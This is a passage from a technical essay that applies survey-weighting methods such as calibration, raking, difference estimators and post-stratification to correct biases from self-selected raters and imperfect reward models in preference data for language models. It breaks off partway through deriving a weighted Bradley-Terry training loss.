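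With a single grouping variable, the expected error within a group is approximately the covariance between people's probability of joining and their answers, divided by the group's average probability of joining. Of the 5,000 older users, 2,000 prefer detail and 3,000 prefer brevity. If those who prefer detail join at a rate of 8.25 per thousand and the others at 4.5 per thousand, the expected result is 30 volunteers, 55% of whom prefer detail. The covariance is then 0.0009 and the average rate 0.006, so the older group's estimate is 0.15 too high. Half the population is older, which gives the overall error of 0.075.

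Weighting can make an estimate worse. If only 20% of older volunteers liked detail, the surplus of young people in the pool would partly offset the error caused by the older volunteers' unusual tastes. Weighting by age alone would remove that offset and increase the error.

| Older volunteers who prefer detail | Raw share | Weighted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
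| 55% | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

### Two ways for calibration to be right

Ignorable selection and overlap are enough for post-stratification, where every combination of traits is its own group. They are not enough if the developer matches only margins. In an example based on one by Hartman and colleagues, women with degrees, women without, men with and men without each make up a quarter of the population. A policy has the support of 80% of women with degrees and 20% of everyone else, so overall support is 35%. The sample is half women and half graduates, as it should be, but three quarters of the women in it have degrees and three quarters of the men don't. Both margins already match, so calibration changes nothing, and the estimate is 3/8 × 0.8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 42.5%. This happens even though the people sampled in each of the four groups are perfectly typical of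 it. (In the paper's own table, three quarters of the men have degrees as well. That contradicts the stated education margin, and calibrating on education would then give the right answer.)

Calibration on margins does work if, in addition to ignorable selection, either of two further conditions holds.

If the average answer is linear in the auxiliary variables, residuals average zero among people with the same traits, so the covariance above is zero on average, whatever form selection takes. Linearity fails in the policy example because a degree raises support among women but has no effect among men.

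Alternatively, selection may have the same form as the weights. Raking produces weights of the form $e^{x_k^\top\lambda}$. Suppose the probability of taking part is log-linear,

$$p_k = e^{-x_k^\top\gamma},$$

so that each trait multiplies it by a fixed factor. The ideal weight $1/p_k = e^{x_k^\top\gamma}$ then has the raking form. It also satisfies the calibration equations on average, by the same argument that showed the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to be unbiased. As the pool grows, the raked weights therefore approach the ideal ones, and the answers can depend on the traits in any way at all. The raked weights for the 100 raters, for example, are right if younger people joined at 2.11 times the rate of older people at either level of education, and graduates at 2.03 times the rate of non-graduates at either age. The chi-square weights need a different condition, namely that $1/p_k$ itself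 is linear in the traits.

An estimator is doubly robust if it is right when either of two models is right. Hartman and colleagues give a slightly weaker condition, linear ignorability, that covers both cases. It requires the part of the answer that is not linear in the auxiliary variables to be independent of the part of selection that those variables do not capture in the required form. Double robustness is an advantage, but both models still assume that the developer has recorded the traits that matter, so neither helps with the pool of unusual older volunteers.

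A developer can also estimate the participation probabilities directly. *Calibration Techniques for Model-based Prediction and Doubly Robust Estimation* (Wu, 2023) describes the usual setup, which combines the volunteer sample with a probability sample that recorded the same traits but need not have asked the question of interest. The developer fits a model, often logistic, of who volunteers, and weights each volunteer by one over the fitted probability. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood tends to be more stable. Solving the calibration equations for its parameters instead makes the weighted traits match their totals and still protects the estimate if the answer is linear in the traits. Raking solves these equations with a log-linear model.

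Wu also sets out a version that adds an explicit model $m(x)$ of the answer:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{k\in U} m(x_k) + \sum_{k\in s}\frac{y_k - m(x_k)}{\hat p_k}\right]$$

The second sum averages zero if $m$ is right, and it corrects the errors in $m$ if the participation probabilities are right. The formula allows nonlinear models of the answer, but it doesn't protect against bias if both models are wrong. Ignorable selection cannot be tested from the pool alone. For that reason, *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (Yang and Kim, 2020) lists sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the estimate would move if such assumptions failed, among the topics that need more research.

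Hartman and colleagues instead try to make the linear condition easier to satisfy. Their method, kernel balancing, describes each person by how similar they are to every person in the sample. The similarity of two people with traits $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/b}$, which is 1 if their traits are identical and falls toward zero as their traits grow further apart, at a rate set by $b$. The method then chooses weights that make the weighted average similarities in the sample nearly equal to the averages in the population. A very wide range of smooth functions of the traits, including interactions such as the one between sex and education, is close to linear in these similarities. Kernel balancing therefore roughly matches the whole joint distribution without anyone having to list the interactions. Exact matching is usually impossible, so the method concentrates on the directions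 in which a mismatch could cause the most bias. It needs trait data for individuals in the population, whereas raking needs only totals, and it cannot balance unrecorded traits.

### The price in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

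In the running example, 70 younger raters each have a weight of 0.714 and 30 older raters each have a weight of 1.667. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 119, so the effective sample size is 100²/119, or about 84. The 100 weighted raters give the precision of 84 equally weighted ones, which widens the confidence interval by about 9%. Raking on education as well lowers the effective sample size to 75. A pool with 95 younger raters and only 5 older ones would have an effective sample size of 19, because each older rater would have a weight of 10.

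This is consistent with the earlier result that calibrating on age was equivalent to hiring 20 more raters. That sample was random and already close to half younger and half older, so the weights barely varied and the developer gained precision from knowing that age predicts the answer. Kish's formula leaves out that gain and counts only the variance added by uneven weights, which outweighs the gain in a lopsided pool.

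Whether weighting reduces the expected squared error depends on the number of raters. If selection is ignorable given age, weighting removes a bias of 0.2 times the gap in preference between the age groups, but raises the variance by 19%. With 100 raters, the expected squared error falls only if the groups differ by more than about 11 percentage points; with 10,000 raters, a gap of about one point is enough. Collecting more judgments from the same raters doesn't change these thresholds. If 100 raters each judge the same 500 prompts, the developer has 50,000 preference pairs, but the estimate for any one prompt still rests on 100 people's tastes.

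Kish's formula uses the weights but not the answers, so it cannot detect bias. The pool of unusual older volunteers also has an effective size of 84, but its estimate is off by 0.075.

### What happened when pollsters tried it

Pollsters have weighted self-selected samples for years, and they can sometimes check the results against reliable figures. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used more than 30,000 interviews that three commercial vendors conducted in the summer of 2016 with people who had chosen to join online panels. The researchers tested raking, matching and weighting by estimated probability of participation, alone and in combination, on samples of 2,000 to 8,000. They compared the resulting estimates on 24 questions, from smoking to voting, with figures from high-quality federal surveys.

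Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting on age, sex, race, education and region reduced this average bias to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it further, but the lowest average bias from any method at any sample size was 6.0 points, about 30% below the unweighted figure. The choice of variables mattered far more than the choice of method. Elaborate methods never improved on simple raking by more than 0.3 points, and weighting by estimated participation probabilities alone never improved on it. When the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, the average bias of raking on the full set of variables stayed at 6.3 points, while the reported margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5.

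Demographic weighting helped little partly because Pew had asked the vendors to fill demographic quotas, which corrected some of the bias before weighting. A rater pool recruited without quotas would probably benefit more from demographic weighting. Adding the political variables helped most on political engagement, where the average bias was 22.3 points unweighted, 19.4 after demographic weighting and 10.6 with the political variables added. They made little difference to questions about family life and slightly worsened the bias on personal finances. This pattern follows from the covariance formula, since weighting on a variable can remove bias only from answers related to that variable.

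A later Pew Research Center study, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based ones, which together included 29,937 American adults interviewed in the summer of 2021. The opt-in samples had about twice the average error of the probability-based samples.

A large size does not make a self-selected sample accurate either. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three weighted surveys with official counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per wave, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000 from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage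 points and Household Pulse by 14, while the Axios-Ipsos poll was off by 4.2.

To explain the errors, Bradley and colleagues used a decomposition from Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*. The error of an unweighted average is the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by the fraction of the population that takes part. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations turns this into

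$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the sample average, $\bar y_N$ is the population average, $\rho$ is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population, $n$ is the sample size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. For the 100 raters with unusual older volunteers, $N$ is 10,000, the square root is 9.95, and $\sigma$ is 0.49. An error of 0.125 therefore needs a correlation of only 0.026. With weights, $\rho$ becomes the correlation between the answer and weighted participation, and $n$ becomes Kish's effective size. Weighting by age lowers the correlation to 0.014 but raises the square root to 10.9, which gives the error of 0.075.

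Random sampling keeps $\rho$ on the order of $1/\sqrt N$, which cancels the growth of the square root in a large population, but self-selection does not keep it that small. The economics blog post *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) presents Meng's hypothetical survey of 2.3 million potential American voters about the 2016 election. The sample matches the electorate on every demographic trait, but the probability of answering is 0.001 lower for Trump voters. Only about 1% of the electorate takes part, so this gap is a tenth of the average response rate and moves the estimate by about 2.5 points. That equals the standard error of a random sample of 400, which is also Meng's figure for the effective sample size of such data. Demographic weighting would not change the estimate, because the demographics already match.

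By the same reasoning, the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine uptake in April 2021 was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The survey did not weight on education or race, and people without degrees, who were less often vaccinated, were underrepresented, which explains part of its error. But Household Pulse weighted on both, which reduced the effective size of its sample from 75,000 to about 16,000, and it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only the Facebook survey's variables, age and gender. The poll's error grew by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's error was 11 points. The difference therefore came mostly from recruitment. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure, so a smaller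 sample did not guarantee accuracy.

The vaccine errors also grew from a few points in January to their peak in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could have happened without any change in people's willingness to respond, because vaccination may have become more closely related to survey response as it came to depend more on personal choice than on eligibility. Similarly, the same raters with the same weights could give accurate estimates for one type of prompt and poor ones for another.

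### How well raters' traits predict their choices

Polling evidence may understate or overstate how well weighting works on preference data, depending on how strongly raters' recorded traits are related to their preferences. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship using 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 raters. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, to predict the rating a given person gave a text. Some versions received only the text, and others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a number identifying the rater.

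For new texts rated by people the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions a little and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number added almost nothing. For people the model had never seen, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone. The earlier gain came mainly from raters whose unusual combination of traits effectively identified them as individuals.

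Weak individual prediction limits what demographic weighting can achieve, but weighting can still be useful because estimating a group's average is much easier than predicting an individual's choice. In the running example, age explains only 17% of the variance in people's choices, despite the 40-point gap between the groups. If the gap were 10 points, age would explain about 1%, and knowing it would hardly improve a model's predictions. The average from a pool with 70% younger raters would still be off by 0.02, four times the sampling error of a pool of 10,000.

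Large individual differences don't necessarily cause bias either. If differences in taste are unrelated to whether people join the pool, they average out over enough raters, though 40 contractors may not be enough. Some of the differences captured by the identifying number probably came from each person's habit of using the high or low end of a five-point scale, which matters much less when raters choose between two responses.

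Individual differences seem to matter less in conversations with chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM preference dataset two years earlier. Each compared four language models without knowing which was which. Models trained on PRISM preferences beat both a generic model and one that received a description of the user. But a model adapted to each participant's own past ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Among the descriptions, a summary of the user's stated and revealed preferences worked about as well as basic demographics such as age, gender and employment status. An 8-billion-parameter model may have learned too little about each person from a few conversations. Or people may mostly want the same things from a short conversation, in which case the mix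 of raters matters less.

The case for using demographics rests on differences between group averages, which Petrova and colleagues found in their rankings by age group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without any profile matched White raters' ratings better than Black raters' ratings. For models without instruction training, the gap was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The gender gap was close to zero, so weighting a pool by gender might change little for such tasks. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) also found that four language models consistently diverged from some demographic groups of raters across four collections of moderated content. Demographics also have a practical advantage, since census offices publish the totals.

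The Pew tests, however, show how much adding attitudes to the weighting can help when they are related to the question. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting on region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which raters' values predicted their judgments better than demographics did, and Lai and colleagues cite studies linking perceptions of offensive language to beliefs as well as identity. Willingness to take part is also a trait of this kind. Undark (2024), a science magazine, observes that even a well-weighted poll represents only people who are willing to answer a pollster.

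False answers weaken demographic weighting further. Suppose 6 of the 30 raters who say they are 40 or over are really younger, with younger people's tastes, and each counts 1.67 times. The supposedly older group would then prefer the detailed response 48% of the time instead of 40%, and the weighted share would be 0.64 instead of 0.60, even with ignorable selection. Raters have a reason to misreport their age or education if it gets them more work. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who similarly learn to give whatever answer avoids follow-up questions. Good Authority, a political science site, recounts a 2023 poll of an opt-in panel in which a striking share of respondents aged 18 to 29 appeared to deny the Holocaust. Pew did not find this pattern in a probability sample a few months later. Careless answers or invented ages could produce such a result, and weighting up a small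 group would magnify it.

A developer who suspects that attitudes affect both who becomes a rater and which responses raters choose needs population totals for those attitudes. No census measures attitudes such as a liking for long responses, but in Wu's setup the totals can be estimated from a probability sample. The developer would ask raters and a few thousand randomly chosen people the same short questions, such as how often they use chatbots and how much they enjoy reading, then calibrate the raters to the random sample's answers. The estimated totals would add sampling error, and both groups would have to understand the questions the same way.

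## Correcting averages computed from reward-model scores

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to those of the current one. Last month's logs contain 100,000 prompts. Both policies can respond to every prompt and a reward model can score every response, but having people compare all the pairs would cost too much. For prompt $k$, the difference between the two scores gives a predicted probability that a person would choose the new policy's response, $m_k = \sigma(r_k^{\text{new}} - r_k^{\text{current}})$. These predictions average 0.70.

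The 0.70 has no sampling error because it covers every prompt in the logs, but it can still be wrong. The reward model may score the new policy's style higher than people would. To measure the difference, the developer draws 400 of the prompts at random and asks a rater to compare the two responses to each.

### A random sample of the errors

Let $y_k$ be 1 if the rater chooses the new policy's response to prompt $k$ and 0 otherwise. The difference estimator takes the average prediction over all $N$ prompts and adds the weighted average error on the sampled ones:

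$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{k\in U} m_k + \sum_{k\in s} d_k\,(y_k - m_k)\right]$$

The earlier formula for volunteers has the same form, but using it requires the developer to estimate each person's probability of taking part. In this case the developer drew the sample and knows that every prompt had a 400 in 100,000 chance of being selected, so each design weight $d_k$ is 250.

The Horvitz-Thompson argument works for errors just as it does for answers. Over repeated draws,

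$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in s} d_k\,(y_k - m_k)\Big] = \sum_{k\in U} y_k - \sum_{k\in U} m_k,$$

and adding the total of the predictions leaves the total of the $y_k$. The predictions cancel. As Wu points out, they can be any known numbers at all, so the estimate would be unbiased even if a random-number generator had produced them. They only have to be fixed before the draw.

Suppose the raters choose the new policy's response for 264 of the 400 prompts, a share of 0.66, and the predictions for the same 400 prompts average 0.72. The mean error is −0.06, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√400 = 0.0225, and the 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.68.

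The reward model adds little precision in this example. A choice that goes one way 64% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the 400 ratings alone would give an interval of ±0.047 instead of ±0.044. Adding the 100,000 predictions narrows the interval about as much as adding 55 ratings would. A better predictor would narrow it further, but people disagree about many pairs, and a single prediction per pair can't remove the error this causes.

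The correction also changes only the average. Each pair's scores stay the same, so a policy trained on them would still learn to produce the kinds of responses the reward model currently scores highly, unless the developer retrained the reward model.

### The reward model as an auxiliary variable

The same arithmetic can start from the raters. They chose the new policy 66% of the time, but the sampled prompts happened to be slightly favorable to it, with an average prediction of 0.72 compared with 0.70 in the full logs. Subtracting the excess of 0.02 gives 0.64 again. In this form,

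$$\hat\mu = \bar y_s + \lambda\,(\bar m_U - \bar m_s),$$

where $\bar y_s$ is the raters' share, $\bar m_U$ and $\bar m_s$ are the average predictions in the logs and in the sample, and $\lambda$ is 1. If $\lambda$ is instead the slope from a regression of the raters' choices on the predictions, this is the generalized regression estimator with one auxiliary variable, the reward model's prediction.

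The regression slope matters when the predictor is poor. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) says the difference estimator's variance approaches the Horvitz-Thompson variance when predictions are poor, but it can exceed it. Suppose the developer rounds every prediction to 0 or 1, and the rounded predictions also average 0.70 and match the rater's choice 73% of the time. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.52, and the interval widens to ±0.051, so the developer would do better to ignore the reward model. With the regression slope of 0.41, the interval shrinks to ±0.043.

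Survey statisticians reach the same place through calibration. In 2001 Wu and Sitter proposed model-calibration, which keeps the new weights as close as possible to the design weights while making the weighted total of a model's predictions in the sample equal their total in the population:

$$\sum_{k\in s} w_k\, m_k = \sum_{k\in U} m_k$$

If the distance is chi-square and the weights also add up to $N$, this gives exactly the regression form above. According to Wu, the estimate is close to the truth in large samples whether or not the model is right, and estimating the model's parameters from the sample doesn't change the large-sample variance. Unlike most survey offices, a developer has the individual records that the method needs, because the logs contain every prompt and the reward model can score every response. Getting the known total takes only computing time.

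Machine-learning researchers arrived at the estimator separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine many model predictions with a few human labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the method's estimator of an average is algebraically identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that a later version with an adjustable $\lambda$ is the generalized regression estimator. The newer work adds methods for quantities other than averages, such as medians and regression coefficients, and convenient software. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version that uses survey weights.

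If the reward model had already been trained on the 400 rated pairs, its errors on them would be unusually small, which would make the correction too small. The usual remedy is to split the rated pairs into parts and compute the errors on each part with a model fitted to the other parts.

Survey theory also helps decide which prompts to send to raters. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that it is best to sample more units from groups where the quantity of interest varies more. Here that quantity is the reward model's error. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions and half ask for advice, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.30 for factual questions and 0.56 for advice. The best split of 400 ratings is then about 140 for factual questions and 260 for advice, which reduces the variance of the estimate by 8% compared with 200 of each.

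### When the error differs between policies

Developers usually compare several policies, and each policy needs its own correction. Suppose the reward model overrates policy A by 0.02 and policy B, which writes longer responses, by 0.10. A pooled correction subtracts about 0.06 from both, so B's advantage over A remains 0.08 too large. Mozer derives this bias for the general case and notes that more ratings do not reduce it.

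Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested corrections of this kind on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. Five policies responded to every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful policy. A cheap model judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, stood in for human raters, so the experiment tests the statistical corrections but doesn't show how well either model matches people.

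The method fits a curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the cheap judge's score and, optionally, the response's length. It averages the predicted scores over all the prompts, then adds the mean error (GPT-5's score minus the predicted score) on the responses that GPT-5 scored. It computes each error using a curve fitted without that response.

Without correction, the 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. With the correction, and with intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the curve, they contained it about 95% of the time. Both figures exclude the unhelpful policy. The typical error fell by about 70%. The share of policy pairs ranked in the right order rose only from 91% to 94%, so the correction is less useful to a developer who only wants to know which policy is better than to one who needs to know by how much. In the most favorable setting, GPT-5 scored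 5% of about 5,000 prompts, and the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05 instead of $55.

Landesberg and Narayan also checked whether a curve fitted on one policy's responses worked for the others, and they recommend 50 to 200 expensive labels per policy for this check. Three policies passed. For the unhelpful one, the curve overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method did not report a value. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065. A check with few labels can miss errors of that size. With the choices in the worked example, a developer would need about 440 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.06.

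The rated sample also has to have the right mix. In another test, on preference pairs, Landesberg and Narayan lowered the share of pairs that the first response won from about 51% to 30% in the rated sample only, and the estimate was 0.14 too low. A rival method stayed nearly unbiased. It measures how often the judge errs on pairs that each side won, then uses those error rates to correct the judge's overall verdicts. But when the rated sample had the right mix, the rival method's typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the curve.

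Reweighting a policy's old responses to represent a new policy's responses put only 47% of policy pairs in the correct order, about the same as guessing, even after adjustments had raised the effective sample size above 80% of the actual size. One reason was that the old and new responses overlapped too little. For the three policies that differed from the base model, only 19 to 49% of the logged responses were typical of the new policy. The response probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. Generating new responses and scoring them avoided both problems.

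### Random prompts and self-selected raters

The guarantee behind the 0.64 comes from drawing the prompts at random. The developer has a complete list of prompts and can give each one a known inclusion probability. No such list exists for raters. The developer can randomly choose which users to ask for a comparison, but not which of them answer.

The 0.64 is therefore an estimate of what the rater pool prefers. Suppose 70% of the ratings come from people under 40, who choose the new policy 70% of the time, and the rest come from older raters, who choose it 50% of the time. If the two age groups are equally large in the reference population, the population share is 0.60, at the bottom of the interval, and rating more prompts would not remove the difference between 0.64 and 0.60.

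The developer can weight the errors by age. If prompts go to raters at random, the mean error is zero for younger raters and −0.20 for older ones. Giving each group half the weight makes the correction −0.10 and the estimate 0.60. Each comparison's weight is then the product of a prompt factor and a rater factor. The developer knows the prompt factor from the design, but the rater factor is right only if selection is ignorable given age.

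The interval also assumes that the errors are independent. If 20 raters each judge 20 prompts, each rater's tastes affect 20 errors. If errors from the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05, Kish's formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the interval widens to 0.58 to 0.70.

A developer may want an estimate for each group as well as the overall average. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) directs human ratings to the groups whose answers a language model predicts worst. Its method first collects some ratings at random, then trains a second model to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's demographics. It samples further ratings with probability proportional to the predicted error and weights each one by the inverse of its sampling probability.

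The test used two sets of 1,000 ratings, one of politeness and one of offensiveness, from raters recruited through Prolific. Each trial could use 200 ratings, and the average over the full set was treated as the true value. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 20 trials, with GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Ratings and age group | GPT-5.2 alone, best prompt | Corrected, uniform sampling | Corrected, targeted sampling |
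|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, average of age groups | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Politeness, 50 and over | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of age groups | 14.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Offensiveness, 50 and over | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Correction made a large difference for offensiveness and hardly any for politeness. Targeting helped the oldest group a little but made the average over groups worse. The oldest group is very small, and in the politeness trials it received about 12 ratings with targeting and 9 without. Part of the loss in the other groups may come from the sampling rule, which uses the square of the typical error size and so shifts more ratings toward the hardest group. The overall average is most precise when the sampling probabilities are proportional to the typical error size itself.

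Targeting helps only when errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant differences in two further datasets, on irony and hate speech, and concluded that their method would only add noise there. In all these tests, the researchers knew the inclusion probabilities because the ratings already existed and they chose which ones to reveal. A developer who targets older people in a real pool still depends on which of them signed up.

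### Modeling each group's preferences

Another way to adjust for the mix of raters is to model how preferences vary between groups and then average the model's results using census shares. HUMAINE, the comparison of 28 language models by Petrova and colleagues, does this without a reward model. Its statistical model extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties, following a method named after Davidson. Language model $i$ has an overall skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. If $u_i$ is the sum of the adjustments that apply to a particular rater, model $i$'s advantage over model $j$ for that rater is

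$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_i - u_j).$$

The probabilities that $i$ wins, the two tie, and $j$ wins are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ measures how readily people declare a tie. The model is hierarchical. It estimates how much the groups differ in general and pulls each group's adjustment toward zero accordingly, so a few odd votes in one group have limited influence.

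Petrova and colleagues post-stratify by replacing $u_i$ with its population average, weighting each group by its census share. The adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics are additive, so the calculation needs only the margins, as raking does, but it misses interactions, such as a preference found only among older people in one ethnic group. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the adjusted ranking, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

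Averaging scores can give a different result from averaging choices. If 95% of one half of the population and 40% of the other half prefer a model, 67.5% of people prefer it overall. Averaging the two groups' scores and converting the average back to a percentage gives 78%, ignoring ties.

HUMAINE adjusts the mix of people but not the mix of prompts, the reverse of what the developer with the logs can do. Participants chose their own topics, and about 72% of the conversations were requests for information while only 2.4% were for technical help, so the ranking may not apply to a service that people use mainly for programming.

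Pollsters call this approach multilevel regression and post-stratification. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares it with raking on a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men. In the sample, 46% had kept their surname. The multilevel model reduced this to 29% and raking to 26%. The model's estimate had a smaller standard error, about 1.6 points compared with 2.1. Raking more closely matched the population's combination of education and decade of marriage, although neither method had targeted it. Both methods assume ignorable selection and overlap, and their estimates differ by three points, much less than either differs from the sample figure.

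### One predictor for many populations

All these methods start from a chosen reference population. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) instead train a predictor whose averages should stay accurate for many populations, including ones not specified in advance.

Let $X$ be the recorded traits, $Y$ the answer and $\tilde p(X)$ the prediction. The importance weight $w(X)$ is the probability of those traits in the target population divided by their probability in the source data. If selection is ignorable and there is overlap, the error in the predicted average for the target is

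$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\tilde p(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big].$$

The right-hand side involves only the source data. A developer who doesn't know $w$ can therefore require the weighted errors to be small for every function in a large class $C$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[c(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big]\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

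If $w$ belongs to the class, the predicted average is off by at most $\alpha$. Kim and colleagues call this property multicalibration, a term from probability calibration and fairness research. Their training algorithm looks for a function in the class for which the errors do not average to nearly zero, adjusts the predictions to reduce that average error, and repeats.

In the age example, the developer would give the predictor the rater's age and require its errors to average zero in each age group. The predictions would then average 0.70 for younger people and 0.50 for older people. The estimate would be 0.60 for a population split evenly between the two groups and 0.52 for a service with 90% older users. The developer could compute both estimates without new ratings or weights, whereas weighting by estimated participation probabilities would require fitting a new model for each population.

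An ordinary reward model cannot correct for a change in the mix of raters, because it receives only the prompt and the response. It could correct for a change in the mix of prompts if its errors averaged zero on programming questions, medical questions and every other type whose share might change. Zero average error within each group guarantees accurate averages only when populations differ solely in their mix of recorded traits. If older volunteers like detail more than other older people do, a predictor that uses age and is trained on the volunteers' ratings will apply their preference to older people in every population.

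The difference estimator accepts any predictor, including a universally adaptable one. A developer could use an adaptable predictor for quick estimates across many services, then correct the averages for the most important services with human ratings on a few hundred prompts drawn from their logs.

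## From a weighted average to a weighted training loss

To change a reward model's scores, and not just an average of them, a developer has to put the weights into the training loss. The weighted loss is easy to write down, but working out which survey guarantees still hold is harder because the fitted parameters are the solution of an equation, not an average.

### The equation that the weights change

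Suppose rater $k$ has calibration weight $w_k$ and judged $n_k$ pairs. Write $z_{kj}$ for the $j$-th of these pairs (a prompt and two responses), and let $y_{kj}$ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Write $\Delta_\theta(z)$ for the score gap, the first response's score minus the second's. The weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_k \frac{w_k}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\Big[y_{kj}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta(z_{kj})\big) + (1-y_{kj})\log\sigma\big(-\Delta_\theta(z_{kj})\big)\Big].$$

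Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, weight raters this way, although they train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Without the division by $n_k$, someone who judged 200 pairs would count ten times as much as someone with the same weight who judged 20. Sana, Wu and Wells also divide the loss in each training batch by the batch's total weight, so that a batch with several heavily weighted raters doesn't cause an outsized update.

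The loss is lowest where its gradient is zero, so the fitted parameters satisfy

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \big(y_{kj}-\sigma(\Delta_\theta(z_{kj}))\big)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta(z_{kj}) = 0.$$

Each term is a prediction error, the rater's choice minus the predicted probability, multiplied by how strongly each parameter moves the score gap for that pair. (This assumes that the network cannot reproduce every recorded choice. If it can, the weights may stop mattering, a problem studied by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*)

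With one pair and 100 raters, the only parameter to fit is the gap $\Delta$, and the equation reduces to $\sum_k w_k(y_k - \sigma(\Delta)) = 0$. The predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ must then equal the weighted share, so in this case the weighted loss gives the same probability as the weighted average. Equal weights give a probability of 0.68 and a gap of 0.754, while the age weights give 0.60 and 0.405.

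With more parameters there are more sums to balance. Let $g_k(\theta)$ be rater $k$'s contribution to the gradient, averaged over the pairs that rater judged. If selection is ignorable and the expected contribution is linear in the auxiliary variables $x_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k(\theta)\mid x_k] = B(\theta)\,x_k,$$

then the weighted gradient is correct on average, by the same one-line argument that worked for linear answers. The coefficients $B(\theta)$ depend on the parameters, however, so the relation between traits and gradient changes as training moves the parameters, and it can be linear at one setting and not at another.

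Suppose people bring their own prompts, and one parameter $\delta$ sets the score gap on medical ones. The expected contribution of a person with traits $x$ is

$$P(\text{medical}\mid x)\,\big(q(x)-\sigma(\delta)\big),$$

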